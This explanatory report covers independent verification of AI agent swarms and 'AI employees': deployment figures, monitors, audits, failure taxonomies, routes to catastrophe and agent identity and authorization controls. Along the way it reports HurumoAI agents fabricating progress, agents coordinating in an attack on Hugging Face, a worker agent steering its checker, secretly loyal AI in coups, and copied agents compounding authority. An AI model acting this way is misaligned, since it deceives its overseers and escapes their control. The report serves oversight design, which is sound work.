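# Independent Verification of AI Agent Swarms and "AI Employees"

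## Agent swarms, AI employees and the idea of an independent check

Independent verification of AI agents means having their work and conduct checked by a party that does not fail for the same reasons as the agents, or because the company running them wants it to. Accountants, bank supervisors and armed forces developed most of the ideas behind it long before AI agents existed. Companies now need it for AI because they run dozens or thousands of agents, and at one AI developer tens of thousands, which together produce more than any human staff could read. Companies often give the checking to other agents as well.

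An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, with limited human supervision. *Should bosses be paid less for managing AI bots?* (Clark, 2026), a newspaper column about managers whose staff are replaced by software, gives the examples of checking an invoice, browsing the web and sending an email. To run an agent, a program gives a language model a task and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request to use one of them, such as opening a file or searching for a supplier. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a step limit. Only what the program saved remains between runs. Two agents with different job titles may therefore use the same model and differ only in their instructions and in the tools and files they can access.

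### From one agent to a staff of sixty-two

When a job is too large or too varied for one loop, developers add an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. Defra, the British ministry for environment and farming, built a small, easy-to-follow example in early 2025. Defra's *Agent swarms* describes an orchestrator directing three agents that read farming policy documents: one criticised the writing, one looked for missing information, and one flagged vague language and unclear requirements. The orchestrator chose each agent based on the discussion so far, not in a fixed order. A human reviewer then approved the analysis or sent it back, and a cap on tool calls kept the agents from running indefinitely. Defra tried only two variants of Claude, Anthropic's model family, and had no measure yet of how good the analysis was.

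All three agents in Defra's design shared the full conversation history, so that each could build on what the others had found. This probably makes the analysis richer, but the last agent to comment has already read what the other two said. If all three agree that a clause is clear, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

People use "swarm" to mean many agents working on one problem at the same time, usually for hours or days, after which the swarm is disbanded. In April 2026, Anthropic ran one to study a question in AI safety research, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The swarm had nine agents, which shared findings through a common forum, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the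 gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling, over 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. Humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Software swarms can be much larger. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reported in January 2026 that hundreds of its agents had worked for close to a week on building a web browser from scratch and had written more than a million lines of code. Some agents planned tasks, others carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor had at first included a separate role for quality control and resolving conflicts, but removed it because it slowed everything else down. The line count is Cursor's own figure, and it doesn't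 show whether the browser works.

An AI employee is a longer-lived agent with a standing role, a name or job title, and its own accounts. The term is commercial and has no meaning in employment law, and nobody can sue an AI employee or put it under oath. NEC's *コーポレート AI・Workforce 部門 詳細*, the Japanese technology company's August 2026 description of its own "AI workforce" division, shows how closely such a system can imitate an office. NEC creates AI employees as business needs arise and appoints each to a role by job description. One of them, whose personal name is based on the Japanese word for accounts, writes management reports. AI managers above it check the quality of the output, monitor costs and run a weekly survey in which the AI employees report problems and propose improvements. An AI board meets weekly to deliberate and pass resolutions. An AI division head monitors the whole division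 on a dashboard and reports to human executives, who keep final oversight. NEC does not give the number of AI employees in the document.

Uravation, a Japanese firm that sells AI training, consulting and development, has published the most complete description of a small agent population (all the agents one organisation runs, including copies of one model in different roles). It released the material on 10 September 2026, and ITmedia, a technology news publisher, then went through it. Uravation has 62 agents, with nine managers and 53 workers spread over nine departments, from sales support and accounting to website monitoring and human resources. More than 250 automated jobs run around the clock. The agent that tracks the progress of tasks runs every 60 seconds, the one that prepares meetings every five minutes, and the one that sorts email every half hour. A backup agent copies the main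 systems to another site at 4:43 a.m. Each task has a status such as "in progress", "awaiting review" or "awaiting a human". The human team designs the work, gives approvals and judges quality.

Between eight and nine o'clock, a Uravation agent whose job is "monitoring the monitoring" inspects about 140 automated jobs to see whether they are running properly. This check is sensible, but it covers only a little over half of the 250, and checking that a job is running is much easier than checking that it does what it should. In the development department, five agents divide up the programming, code review, security checks and testing. Uravation built all 62 of its agents on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it have the same maker, and perhaps the same model, despite their different titles.

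### How many agents companies run

Anthropic has the largest agent population with a published figure. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, which cites the company's statement of 17 September. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as "over 30,000". Anthropic's human staff had passed 3,500 by October, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. That is roughly eight agents per employee on that one platform.

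A newer figure counts hours instead of heads. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published on 16 October, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This ratio covers agents that an employee directs and excludes clusters that run entirely on their own, as 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* explains. The combined hours of both kinds of agent had already overtaken human hours in March. The full ratio for August must therefore be above six, but Anthropic has not published it.

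For anyone organising a check, the study's most telling figure is Wilmers and colleagues' estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and the share of interactive sessions spent managing agents this way rose from 10% to 22%, according to Inc. Russia. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive, told Clark that he has heard people recommend ten agents at once per engineer, but that he has learnt to stop at two or three.

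Anthropic is an odd company to generalise from. In the McKinsey survey that Clark cites, 40% of firms with at least $1 billion in revenue now use agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller firms is flat at 22%. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, only about 15% reported large-scale, coordinated use of several agents, while 43% were expanding their use and 42% were testing a few. Both results can be true, since a firm can use agents widely without coordinating them. The Deloitte shares also add up to 100% without counting any firms that don't use agents, so the share of all firms with large-scale, coordinated use would be below 15%.

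Forecasts need to be treated separately. Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, predicted in December 2026 that the average Fortune 500 company would have 2.5 agents per employee within two years. ITPro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* reports this alongside his pitch for ServiceNow as the "control tower" for those agents, and notes that he did not explain his claim that ServiceNow would have hired 6,000 more people this year without AI. His prediction may turn out to be right, but it is a sales forecast from someone who gains if customers believe it.

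The deployment figures are better than that because they come from actual counts, but in each case the company that runs the agents did the counting. Uravation published its organisation chart partly to show prospective customers how its setup works. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automation inside AI companies depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies themselves. The orders of magnitude are probably right, but an auditor who has to sign off on an exact number should recount from scratch.

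### Testing, monitoring, verification and audit

Companies use four words to describe how they check these agents, often interchangeably. The words have different meanings, and which one applies determines what a customer or regulator may conclude from a clean result.

Testing takes place before anyone relies on a system, using tasks the tester has set. For example, Anthropic gives each model it releases the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. Because the goal and scoring are fixed in advance, the results can be compared across models. But they cover only that task, and a model that does well on it may still behave badly with a customer's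 mailbox.

Monitoring means checking real work as it happens or soon after. Every action of Anthropic's internal agents goes through an automated monitor before execution. Mint reports that in August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 actions that month. Another system reviews transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. These figures don't measure how many bad actions the monitors missed. Detection can also come late. Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* describes an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

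Verification means using evidence to determine whether a particular claim or piece of work is correct. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to the company's code for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. The reviewer is a checker, which here means any agent, program or person whose job is to accept or reject another agent's work or conduct. Anthropic ran the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website.

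An audit is wider and more formal. An outside party examines the whole, or a representative sample, compares it with a standard, and gives an opinion to people who cannot look for themselves. The closest thing to an audit in this field so far is a review published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. Anthropic invited METR to study internal data and interview staff, and METR concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He also wrote that Anthropic redacted a lot of the report and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check. METR had unusual access, but Anthropic chose the examiner and decided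 what the public could read, and METR was estimating a speed rather than judging conduct against a standard. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to go further and embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

Any of the four can be independent or not. A company can test its own product, monitor it with its own software, verify its outputs and call an internal review an audit, and all of that may be useful.

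### Where the demand for independence comes from

The oldest argument for independent checks is about money. Shareholders hand their savings to directors but cannot see the company's books, and the directors who keep those books have an incentive to make them look good. In 1844 the British Parliament required joint-stock companies to appoint auditors. It dropped the requirement in 1856 and restored it in 1900, when it also barred a company's directors and officers from being its auditor. In 1933, after the stock market crash, the United States Congress required independent accountants to certify the financial statements of companies that sell securities to the public.

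The rule did not cover fees. The audited company paid the auditor and could also buy other services from it. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other services to it. Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, after Andersen had approved its false accounts for years. No Andersen partner was an Enron director, but Enron was still Andersen's principal. An auditor's principal is a person or organisation that controls, instructs or pays it. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit.

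Two-person approval came from a more practical worry, that one person acting alone can do great harm. In a bank, the clerk who enters a large payment cannot also release it. This is an example of separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests or performs an action may not also approve it. The American military applies a stricter version to nuclear weapons, under which two authorised people must be present and each must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. That knowledge matters because a second person who merely turns a key on request adds very little protection.

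Banks also came to apply independent checks to the mathematical models they rely on, for instance to predict which borrowers will default. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two American bank supervisors, told banks to have their models validated by people who had not built them and had no stake in their success. The supervisors called this "effective challenge" and said it requires incentives, competence and influence. An independent validator must therefore also understand the mathematics and have enough authority that the head of trading can't ignore their objections.

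Independent checks guard against three different failures: error, self-interest and capture. People tend to miss their own mistakes when they reread their work, but a fresh reader may catch them. A self-interested worker sees the problem but gains by hiding it. Capture happens when fees, habit or pressure from above lead a checker that started out separate to serve the party it was supposed to check. A remedy for one failure may do nothing for the others. For example, two honest accountants who took the same bad course will share its mistakes, and a skilled auditor who fears losing the contract will find very little.

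### When the checker is a copy

Suppose a company replaces the clerk, the clerk's supervisor and the internal auditor with three agents that all run on the same model, or on closely related models from one developer. The organisation chart still shows a separation of duties, but how much protection does that separation still provide?

A second agent's review protects against error less than the chart suggests, and how much less has to be measured. If the model misreads a certain kind of contract, a copy of it with the title "reviewer" may well misread it too. Statisticians describe this overlap by error correlation, which is 0 when two checkers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they always fall on the same cases. Anthropic's code reviewer caught a third of the old bugs, but Anthropic describes those bugs as mistakes that its human engineers had missed. Claude now writes more than 80% of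 the code that Anthropic merges, so the reviewer mostly checks code written by its own model family, and the one-third figure can't be assumed to apply to that code.

An AI agent has no bonus to protect, but the company that runs it may have an interest in a good result, and so may the developer whose model both does the work and grades it. In the same essay, Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, and a Claude judge decided which sessions counted as successes. The judge may be accurate, but a reader outside the company can't tell from the number, and the people and models that produced it were all under Anthropic's direction.

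The greatest loss in replacing a human auditor with a checking agent may be resistance to capture. Enron needed years and a lot of money to compromise its human auditor, and an auditor under pressure can always resign and talk. An operator can change a checking agent's instructions in a minute, or replace the agent with a more lenient one, and this could go unnoticed unless someone outside has a record of the old instructions. The worker agent could also influence the checker, because the checker has to read what the worker wrote and text can steer a language model.

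Human auditors were never fully independent either. They attend the same schools, read the same standards and move into jobs with their clients. A copy of a model that starts without the worker's conversation history at least does not inherit the mistakes made in it. If the copy re-runs a calculation, the result does not depend on which model requested it. Agents are also cheap enough to check everything, as Anthropic's monitor does with a billion decisions a month, whereas human auditors have always had to sample. A checker related to the worker therefore still provides some protection, which is worth keeping.

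But a company that points to its checking agents is asking customers, regulators and its own board to rely on that protection, so they need to know how much it provides. When the worker and checking agents use the same model or related ones, and one principal runs them all, how much protection remains against error, self-interest and capture? What would an outsider have to examine to find out?

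## Deciding what the check must establish

The company's claims about its agents determine what an outsider has to examine. The statement "Independent agents check all our work" is too vague to disprove, because it could mean that the work is right or only that a second agent looked at it. A check is informative only if its organiser has said in advance which findings would count against the company.

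In this invented example, a company uses 600 agents to pay its suppliers. Of these, 500 process invoices, 80 check them and 20 orchestrators assign the work. A processing agent reads an invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, and proposes a payment, which a checking agent then accepts or rejects. The company receives 100,000 invoices a month, or 200 for each processing agent and 1,250 for each checking agent. It also employs four human reviewers. If they split all the invoices between them, each would have about 23 seconds per invoice in a 160-hour working month, so in practice they mostly see the cases that agents send them.

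### Five claims and what would refute them

A check of this company may have to verify five claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

| Claim | A finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The output is correct | The amount, supplier or account in a proposed payment doesn't match the invoice, the order or the delivery record |
| The reported work took place | A checker reports comparing an invoice with the delivery record, but the delivery system has no trace of anyone opening that record |
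| The agent stayed within its authority | An agent approved a payment above its limit, or changed a supplier's bank details without permission |
| Agents meant to be separate were separate | A checker shared a memory file with the agent it was checking, or the two exchanged messages outside the approved channel |
| The population serves the organisation and not a hidden interest | Over many invoices, the agents favour one supplier, manager or software vendor in a way that company policy doesn't explain |

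Checking only the first claim is not enough, even though a company mainly wants its invoices paid correctly. If 98% of proposed payments are correct, a checker that accepts everything without opening a single document will be right 98% of the time. It will have an excellent record but give the company no protection against a batch of forged invoices.

An auditor can check the claim about authority only if someone has written the limits down. If nobody has decided whether a processing agent may edit a supplier's bank details, an auditor who finds that it did so can report a gap in the rules but not a breach. An agent can also exceed its authority while producing a correct result, for example by using a manager's password to pay a genuine bill on time.

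Separation and the absence of a hidden interest are harder to establish because they are negative claims. Finding only innocent messages doesn't prove separation, since a single secret message that the search missed would disprove it. An auditor can still test how good the search was, for example by planting a few forbidden messages and counting how many it finds.

A hidden interest can also belong to a person. A finance director could register a false supplier and create plausible order and delivery records for it. All 600 agents could then do their jobs properly, within their authority and without any forbidden contact, and the company would still lose money. Only someone who traces where the payments end up and doesn't report to the director is likely to find the fraud.

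### Reported work at HurumoAI

A check needs to establish that the reported work took place. Journalist Evan Ratliff told Scientific American that he set up HurumoAI, a start-up in which all the other co-founders and employees were AI agents. One agent reported that the product's performance on mobile phones had improved by 40%, but according to R&D World, nobody had done any development work. The agents also reported user testing and marketing that had never happened. In an essay for *Wired*, quoted by Futurism, Ratliff wrote, "It was all made up."

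A language model asked for a progress report can write a fluent one whether or not there has been progress. Unless the program makes it look up the actual state of the work, it may write whatever such reports usually contain. An agent can do this without any motive, whereas a human employee who did it would normally be hiding something.

HurumoAI's agents then stored their fabrications in memory. According to R&D World, the fabrications stayed there permanently, and the agents later recalled them as true. Someone who checks a report by asking the same agent again, or by asking another agent, may therefore get an answer drawn from the same memory. The two answers will agree, but their agreement isn't further evidence that the report is true. Evidence from outside the agents' own accounts, such as changes to the product's code or recordings of test users, would have been better.

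The agents did some real work. They designed a logo, built a website and eventually released an AI service of their own, according to Marketplace's *What happens when all your coworkers are AI?* (2025). They reported real and invented work in the same confident tone, and Ratliff had to work out which was which. He remarked that 10% was invented, but he had not counted. HurumoAI was one journalist's experiment, run with 2025 models for a podcast, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often the invoice company should expect it.

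### How errors spread between agents

An error can pass from agent to agent without any agent storing it as a fact. Suppose a processing agent reads a price in Canadian dollars as US dollars. It passes on only the number, so the checker won't see the mistake without reopening the invoice. Even if the processing agent notes that the currency is unclear, an orchestrator may cut that note when it shortens the message. The wrong amount could then enter the supplier's file as the usual price, which would make next month's wrong amount look normal.

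*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two real cases from teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one team, the agents worked in a chain, and the later ones settled on a confident answer without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In the other, the agents criticised each other's answers, and a correct minority view disappeared under the pressure to agree.

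In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the arrangement of a team matters. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, holding the tools, instructions and total computing budget equal. The first version covered 180 configurations, each a combination of one model, one arrangement and one set of tasks. A 2026 revision added two sets of programming and command-line tasks, bringing the total to 260. Most teams had three working agents.

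The study became known for a finding in its summary that "independent" agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. "Independent" here means that the agents worked in isolation and a program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Nothing checked the answers, so this is almost the opposite of an independent check. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator reviewed the agents' work before combining it.

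Kim and colleagues define the 17.2 as a measure of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, not a count of wrong answers. They estimated it from the text the agents produced while working. The effect looks much milder when measured by the share of tasks each arrangement completed. The third column below is calculated from the second.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent | Published amplification factor |
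|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Isolated agents, answers joined unchecked | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator plus debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The isolated teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent, which is a real increase but far less than seventeenfold. The larger figure is also hard to interpret, because isolated agents exchange no messages and the same paper reports that their rate of coordination failures is zero. In the study's statistical model, the amplification factor on its own did not significantly predict success. An auditor should therefore not tell the invoice company that a coordinator will cut its wrong payments by three quarters.

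Review helped with particular kinds of error, which is the more useful result. The rate at which agents left out information established in an earlier step was 24.1% in isolated teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Teams that combined an orchestrator with debate had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%, so more contact was not always better. The kind of task mattered even more. On financial analysis, which agents can divide among themselves, centralised teams completed 63% of tasks, against 35% for a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, the rate was 17% for isolated teams and 57% for a single agent. On ordinary office tasks, probably the closest match to invoices, a central orchestrator made almost no difference.

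The largest team in the study had nine agents, so its findings can't safely be extended to 600. Newer models have also come out, and Kim and colleagues tested three of them on web research. With GPT-5.2, isolated teams did worse than a single agent, but with two Gemini models they did slightly better.

### Two lists of what goes wrong

An auditor deciding which failures to look for can start from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) says the taxonomy is based on more than 1,600 annotated records of agent runs from seven software frameworks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites percentages from an earlier set of just over 200 records: about 42% of failures came from how people had specified the system, 37% from poor coordination between agents,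 and 21% from poor verification of the result. These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often a system fails.

Several of MAST's 14 kinds of failure, named in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), correspond to the claims above. "Incorrect verification", where an agent approves a wrong output, bears on correctness. "Reasoning-action mismatch", where an agent's actions don't match its stated reasoning, bears on whether the reported work took place. "Disobey role specification" concerns authority. Secret contact and hidden interests have no entry of their own. One likely reason is that MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, as *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out. A list built from such systems can't include failures that arise only when agents have private information or answer to different principals.

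The Australian government commissioned a second list, from the research organisation Gradient Institute (2025), which covers group behaviour more directly and names six failure modes. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's erratic performance derails a longer process. In a communication failure, misunderstandings pass from agent to agent. Monoculture collapse means that similar agents share a blind spot and all fail together. Conformity bias is groupthink. An agent with a deficient theory of mind misjudges what other agents know or intend. Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents' goals overlap only in part, so that each agent does well by its own goal while the group does badly. The list reflects a point made by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, that agents which are safe individually may not be safe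 as a group. Testing all 600 agents one at a time would miss most of these modes.

The institute's 2026 follow-up, as summarised on the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources website, warns of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. If the invoice company's suppliers start using their own agents to send and negotiate bills, half of each exchange will be missing from the company's records.

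An auditor can use both lists to decide where to look, but neither has been shown to be complete. A company could also set an alarm for every failure on them and present the absence of alarms as proof that its system is reliable. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that superficial monitoring based on its own list of failures can make an unreliable system look trustworthy.

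### Routes to catastrophe

Most failures at the invoice company would cost it money and cause some embarrassment. A catastrophe would require several more steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One route starts with a fault that a whole workforce shares. Suppose the 500 processing agents run on one model, and this model accepts a certain kind of forged letter announcing a supplier's new bank account. A forger who succeeds once can expect to succeed again, and can send letters in the name of every supplier on the same day, whereas some of 500 human clerks would phone the supplier. For the loss to be ruinous, the checkers must also miss the forgery, the payments must leave before anyone notices, and the bank must fail to recall them. Checkers that run on the same model could quite plausibly miss it, and the company can measure this. The other two conditions depend on ordinary precautions,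 such as holding the first payment to a new account for two days. A catastrophe for society would need the same fault to strike places like hospitals or power grids at about the same time, with no manual way to carry on. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources warns of serious consequences for critical infrastructure, but it is not reporting an actual case.

Coordinated action by agents is a different danger from agents failing in the same way, because their actions fit together. It requires a means of coordinating, an aim that the organisation doesn't share, enough access to do harm, and time before humans step in. The first is easy to meet. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, his agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using up $30 of credit before he shut them down. Agents that are supposed to be isolated can also coordinate, as happened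 in July 2026 when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the software platform Hugging Face. Copies of one model might not need messages, since each could guess what the others would do in its place.

There is much less evidence that agents in ordinary business use hold a lasting aim of their own. But agents can still do damage while pursuing an aim that lasts only for one task, and how much they can do depends heavily on their access. At the invoice company, a group of agents that can only propose payments can do far less damage than one that can also approve them and edit the bank details.

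The third route is to replace people with AI systems. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wanted to seize power has so far needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that can do these people's jobs would remove this obstacle, especially if the systems are openly or secretly loyal to one person.

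History supports the first step of this argument. Human refusal is valuable, though it is unreliable and works best when many people would each have to go along. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper and her internal audit team uncovered $3.8 billion of false accounting at the telephone company WorldCom. But Betty Vinson, an accountant there, had made the false entries even though she believed they were wrong and had thought about resigning.

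The invoice company has four such people left. A finance director who wants to pay a false supplier has to deceive or win over only those four, and may be able to decide which cases reach them. The agents might refuse an openly fraudulent instruction, because developers train models to decline some harmful requests. However, each processing agent sees about 200 invoices a month and probably none of the office gossip. An agent that sees only one tidy invoice has no reason to refuse it, even if a clerk might have noticed that the supplier's address is the director's house.

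Davidson's remedy, proposed on a Future of Life Institute podcast, is to use AIs that follow the law and the company's rules, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people instead of obeying only the chief executive. Such agents might report more readily than human staff, since they have no salary to lose. But the remedy fails if the director can rewrite their instructions or intercept their reports, so an outsider would have to verify that neither is possible. A political coup would also need AI that can replace much of an army or a civil service, and courts and voters who can't stop it. Inside a company, the safeguard of staff refusing orders can disappear without either condition, as soon as the clerks leave.

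### Objections

A company can log agents far more closely than people, which is the best reason to think all of this is too gloomy. It can save every document an agent received, every message it sent and every tool it used. It can also give a copy of the agent the same invoice again and see whether the answer changes, which no employer can do with a clerk. For the claims about work and authority, agents could well be easier to verify than humans. Each month, a simple program without AI could compare all 100,000 checkers' reports with the delivery system's own list of opened records.

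That advantage depends on what goes into the log. HurumoAI's memory was also a record, and the agents had filled it with events that never happened. An entry that the delivery system writes when an agent opens a file is much better evidence than the agent's own note that it did so. The company under examination usually owns the logs, and they are weaker evidence of separation and hidden interests, because they cover only the channels someone thought to record and a director's fraudulent order can look like any other order.

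Another objection is that human offices also have false progress reports and collusion, yet nobody demands proof of all five claims from them. This is fair, and it is a reason to match the check to the stakes. If agents only draft letters that a person reads and signs, checking the letters may be enough. The invoice company's agents move money, and the company relies on 80 of them to catch the mistakes of 500 others, so its check must cover authority and separation. Neither can be checked if all 600 agents log in through one shared account, because the log would show that an agent changed a supplier's bank details but not which one.

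## Identifying every agent and keeping its duties apart

The invoice company has to start by giving each of its 600 agents its own login. In August 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, advised companies to give agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST also warns against letting an agent log in as the employee who uses it, because in finance and health care any doubt about who acted is a legal problem as well as a security one.

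### Building the inventory

An auditor should look for agents in the systems that agents use, because the company's organisation chart lists only those that someone added. At the invoice company, three records should reveal most of the agents: the accounts that logged in to the payment, order and delivery systems, the schedule of automated jobs, and the model developer's bill. Suppose the chart shows 600 agents, but 612 non-human accounts were active last month. The extra 12 may be harmless leftovers from testing, but until the company explains them, the auditor can't say who was responsible for any payments they handled.

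The auditor then fills in a record for each agent and checks every entry against something other than the company's word. For one invented checking agent, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Example | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checker-037 | The login system has this name, and only one agent uses it |
| Model and instructions | Exact version name, plus a copy of the instruction text | Compare with the requests that reached the model developer |
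| Tools | Can read invoices, orders and delivery records, and can accept or reject a payment | Have the agent try something else and see whether the system blocks it |
| Credentials | One token, valid for an hour, for payments up to $10,000 | Get the list of valid tokens from the payment system |
| Memory | Its own notes file | Look up which other agents can read or write the file |
| Deployed by | A named employee | Find the change request and ask the employee |
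| Takes instructions from | Orchestrator-18 and two administrators | Send it an order from an agent that isn't on the list |

The memory entry is easy to neglect, but if Checker-037 reads notes that a processing agent wrote, that agent can in effect tell it what to expect. The model entry needs an exact version, since a developer can change a hosted model without changing its product name.

Agents that exist for only a few minutes are hard to list. NIST has asked industry whether an agent's identity should persist or last for a single task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The invoice company could do both by giving Checker-037 a permanent entry and a new serial number each time it starts. An auditor could then use the entry to find who is responsible for the agent, and the serial number to find which instructions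 it had when it approved a particular payment.

### Credentials and delegated authority

An identifier is only a name, so an agent also needs a credential to prove that the name is its own. Many business systems use tokens, which are short pieces of data that one system issues and another checks. When Checker-037 starts, it proves to the company's identity service which program it is. The service issues a token containing the agent's name, the manager it acts for, the actions it may take and an expiry time. The agent attaches this token to its request to approve a payment. The payment system checks the token and records the agent's and manager's names with the approval.

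This is delegation, in which the agent acts under its own name with part of someone else's authority. If it hands work to another agent, the next token should name both agents and permit no more than the first token did. Otherwise a request could gain authority as it passes from one agent to the next.

Anyone who steals an agent's token may be able to act as the agent until the token expires. According to @IT, NIST therefore favours short-lived, narrow credentials for short-lived agents over long-lived keys, which can end up in settings files and logs. Companies can build on existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0 for delegating access, SPIFFE for identifying running programs, and DPoP for making stolen tokens harder to use.

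NIST hasn't finished its work on agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, put draft questions to industry in February and received more than 600 responses. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens. The newest document, a blog post of 27 October titled *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and humans should step in when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should go into a record that it can't alter.

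NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practical guide. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is still inviting comments, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) A vendor that advertises its agent identities as meeting a NIST standard for agents is therefore citing a standard NIST hasn't yet issued, but an auditor can already use the ten principles as a checklist.

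### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

An inventory of agents can change in a second, while an inventory of employees changes when someone joins or leaves. Anyone with access can copy an agent, replace it with a newer version or restore an old one, and some agents can edit their own code or switch to a different model.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how authority can grow when agents produce successors, even if every step looks acceptable. In its example, an agent allowed to spend 100 units produces two successors. Each successor stays within the original limit, so a system that checks them one at a time approves both, but together they can spend 200. Successors can also combine permissions. If one can read sensitive data and the other can send messages to outsiders, together they can leak the data, although nobody authorised any agent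 to do that.

Their remedy is a ledger outside the agents' reach and a broker, a program that checks the ledger before it lets any consequential action through. Copying an agent, in their words, "creates principals, not authority". The copies have to share whatever the original had left, under a rule that covers the whole family:

*amount already spent by all versions + amount still available to all active versions ≤ original grant*

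Suppose a checking agent at the invoice company may approve payments totalling $50,000, and it has approved $20,000 when the company splits it into two copies. The copies can divide the remaining $30,000, for example as $18,000 and $12,000, and the original loses its authority at the same moment. If only one agent may hold a permission, only one of the copies can receive it.

Replacing an agent follows the same logic. The ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single step, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both able to approve payments. Restoring an old version doesn't restore its old allowance. If the copy with the $18,000 allowance approves $8,000 and then starts making mistakes, the company can replace it with last month's software, but the restored version gets a new identity, needs a new approval and can have at most the remaining $10,000.

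When the company withdraws an agent's authority, it also has to withdraw the authority of every version descended from that agent. The ledger marks the agent's line, and the broker refuses every later request from any agent in that line. The company doesn't need to find all the copies first, because a copy that was offline at the time will fail the next time it tries to do anything consequential.

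Zhu and Wang record eight facts about each version of an agent to detect when it has modified itself. These include fingerprints of its code, memory rules, model settings and installed skills. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. A version with a different fingerprint counts as a new agent and starts with no authority. Someone has to approve it, and the approver must not be controlled by the same party as whoever proposed the change. Zhu and Wang check who controls the approver rather than relying on its name, because an agent could otherwise create ten approvers with different names.

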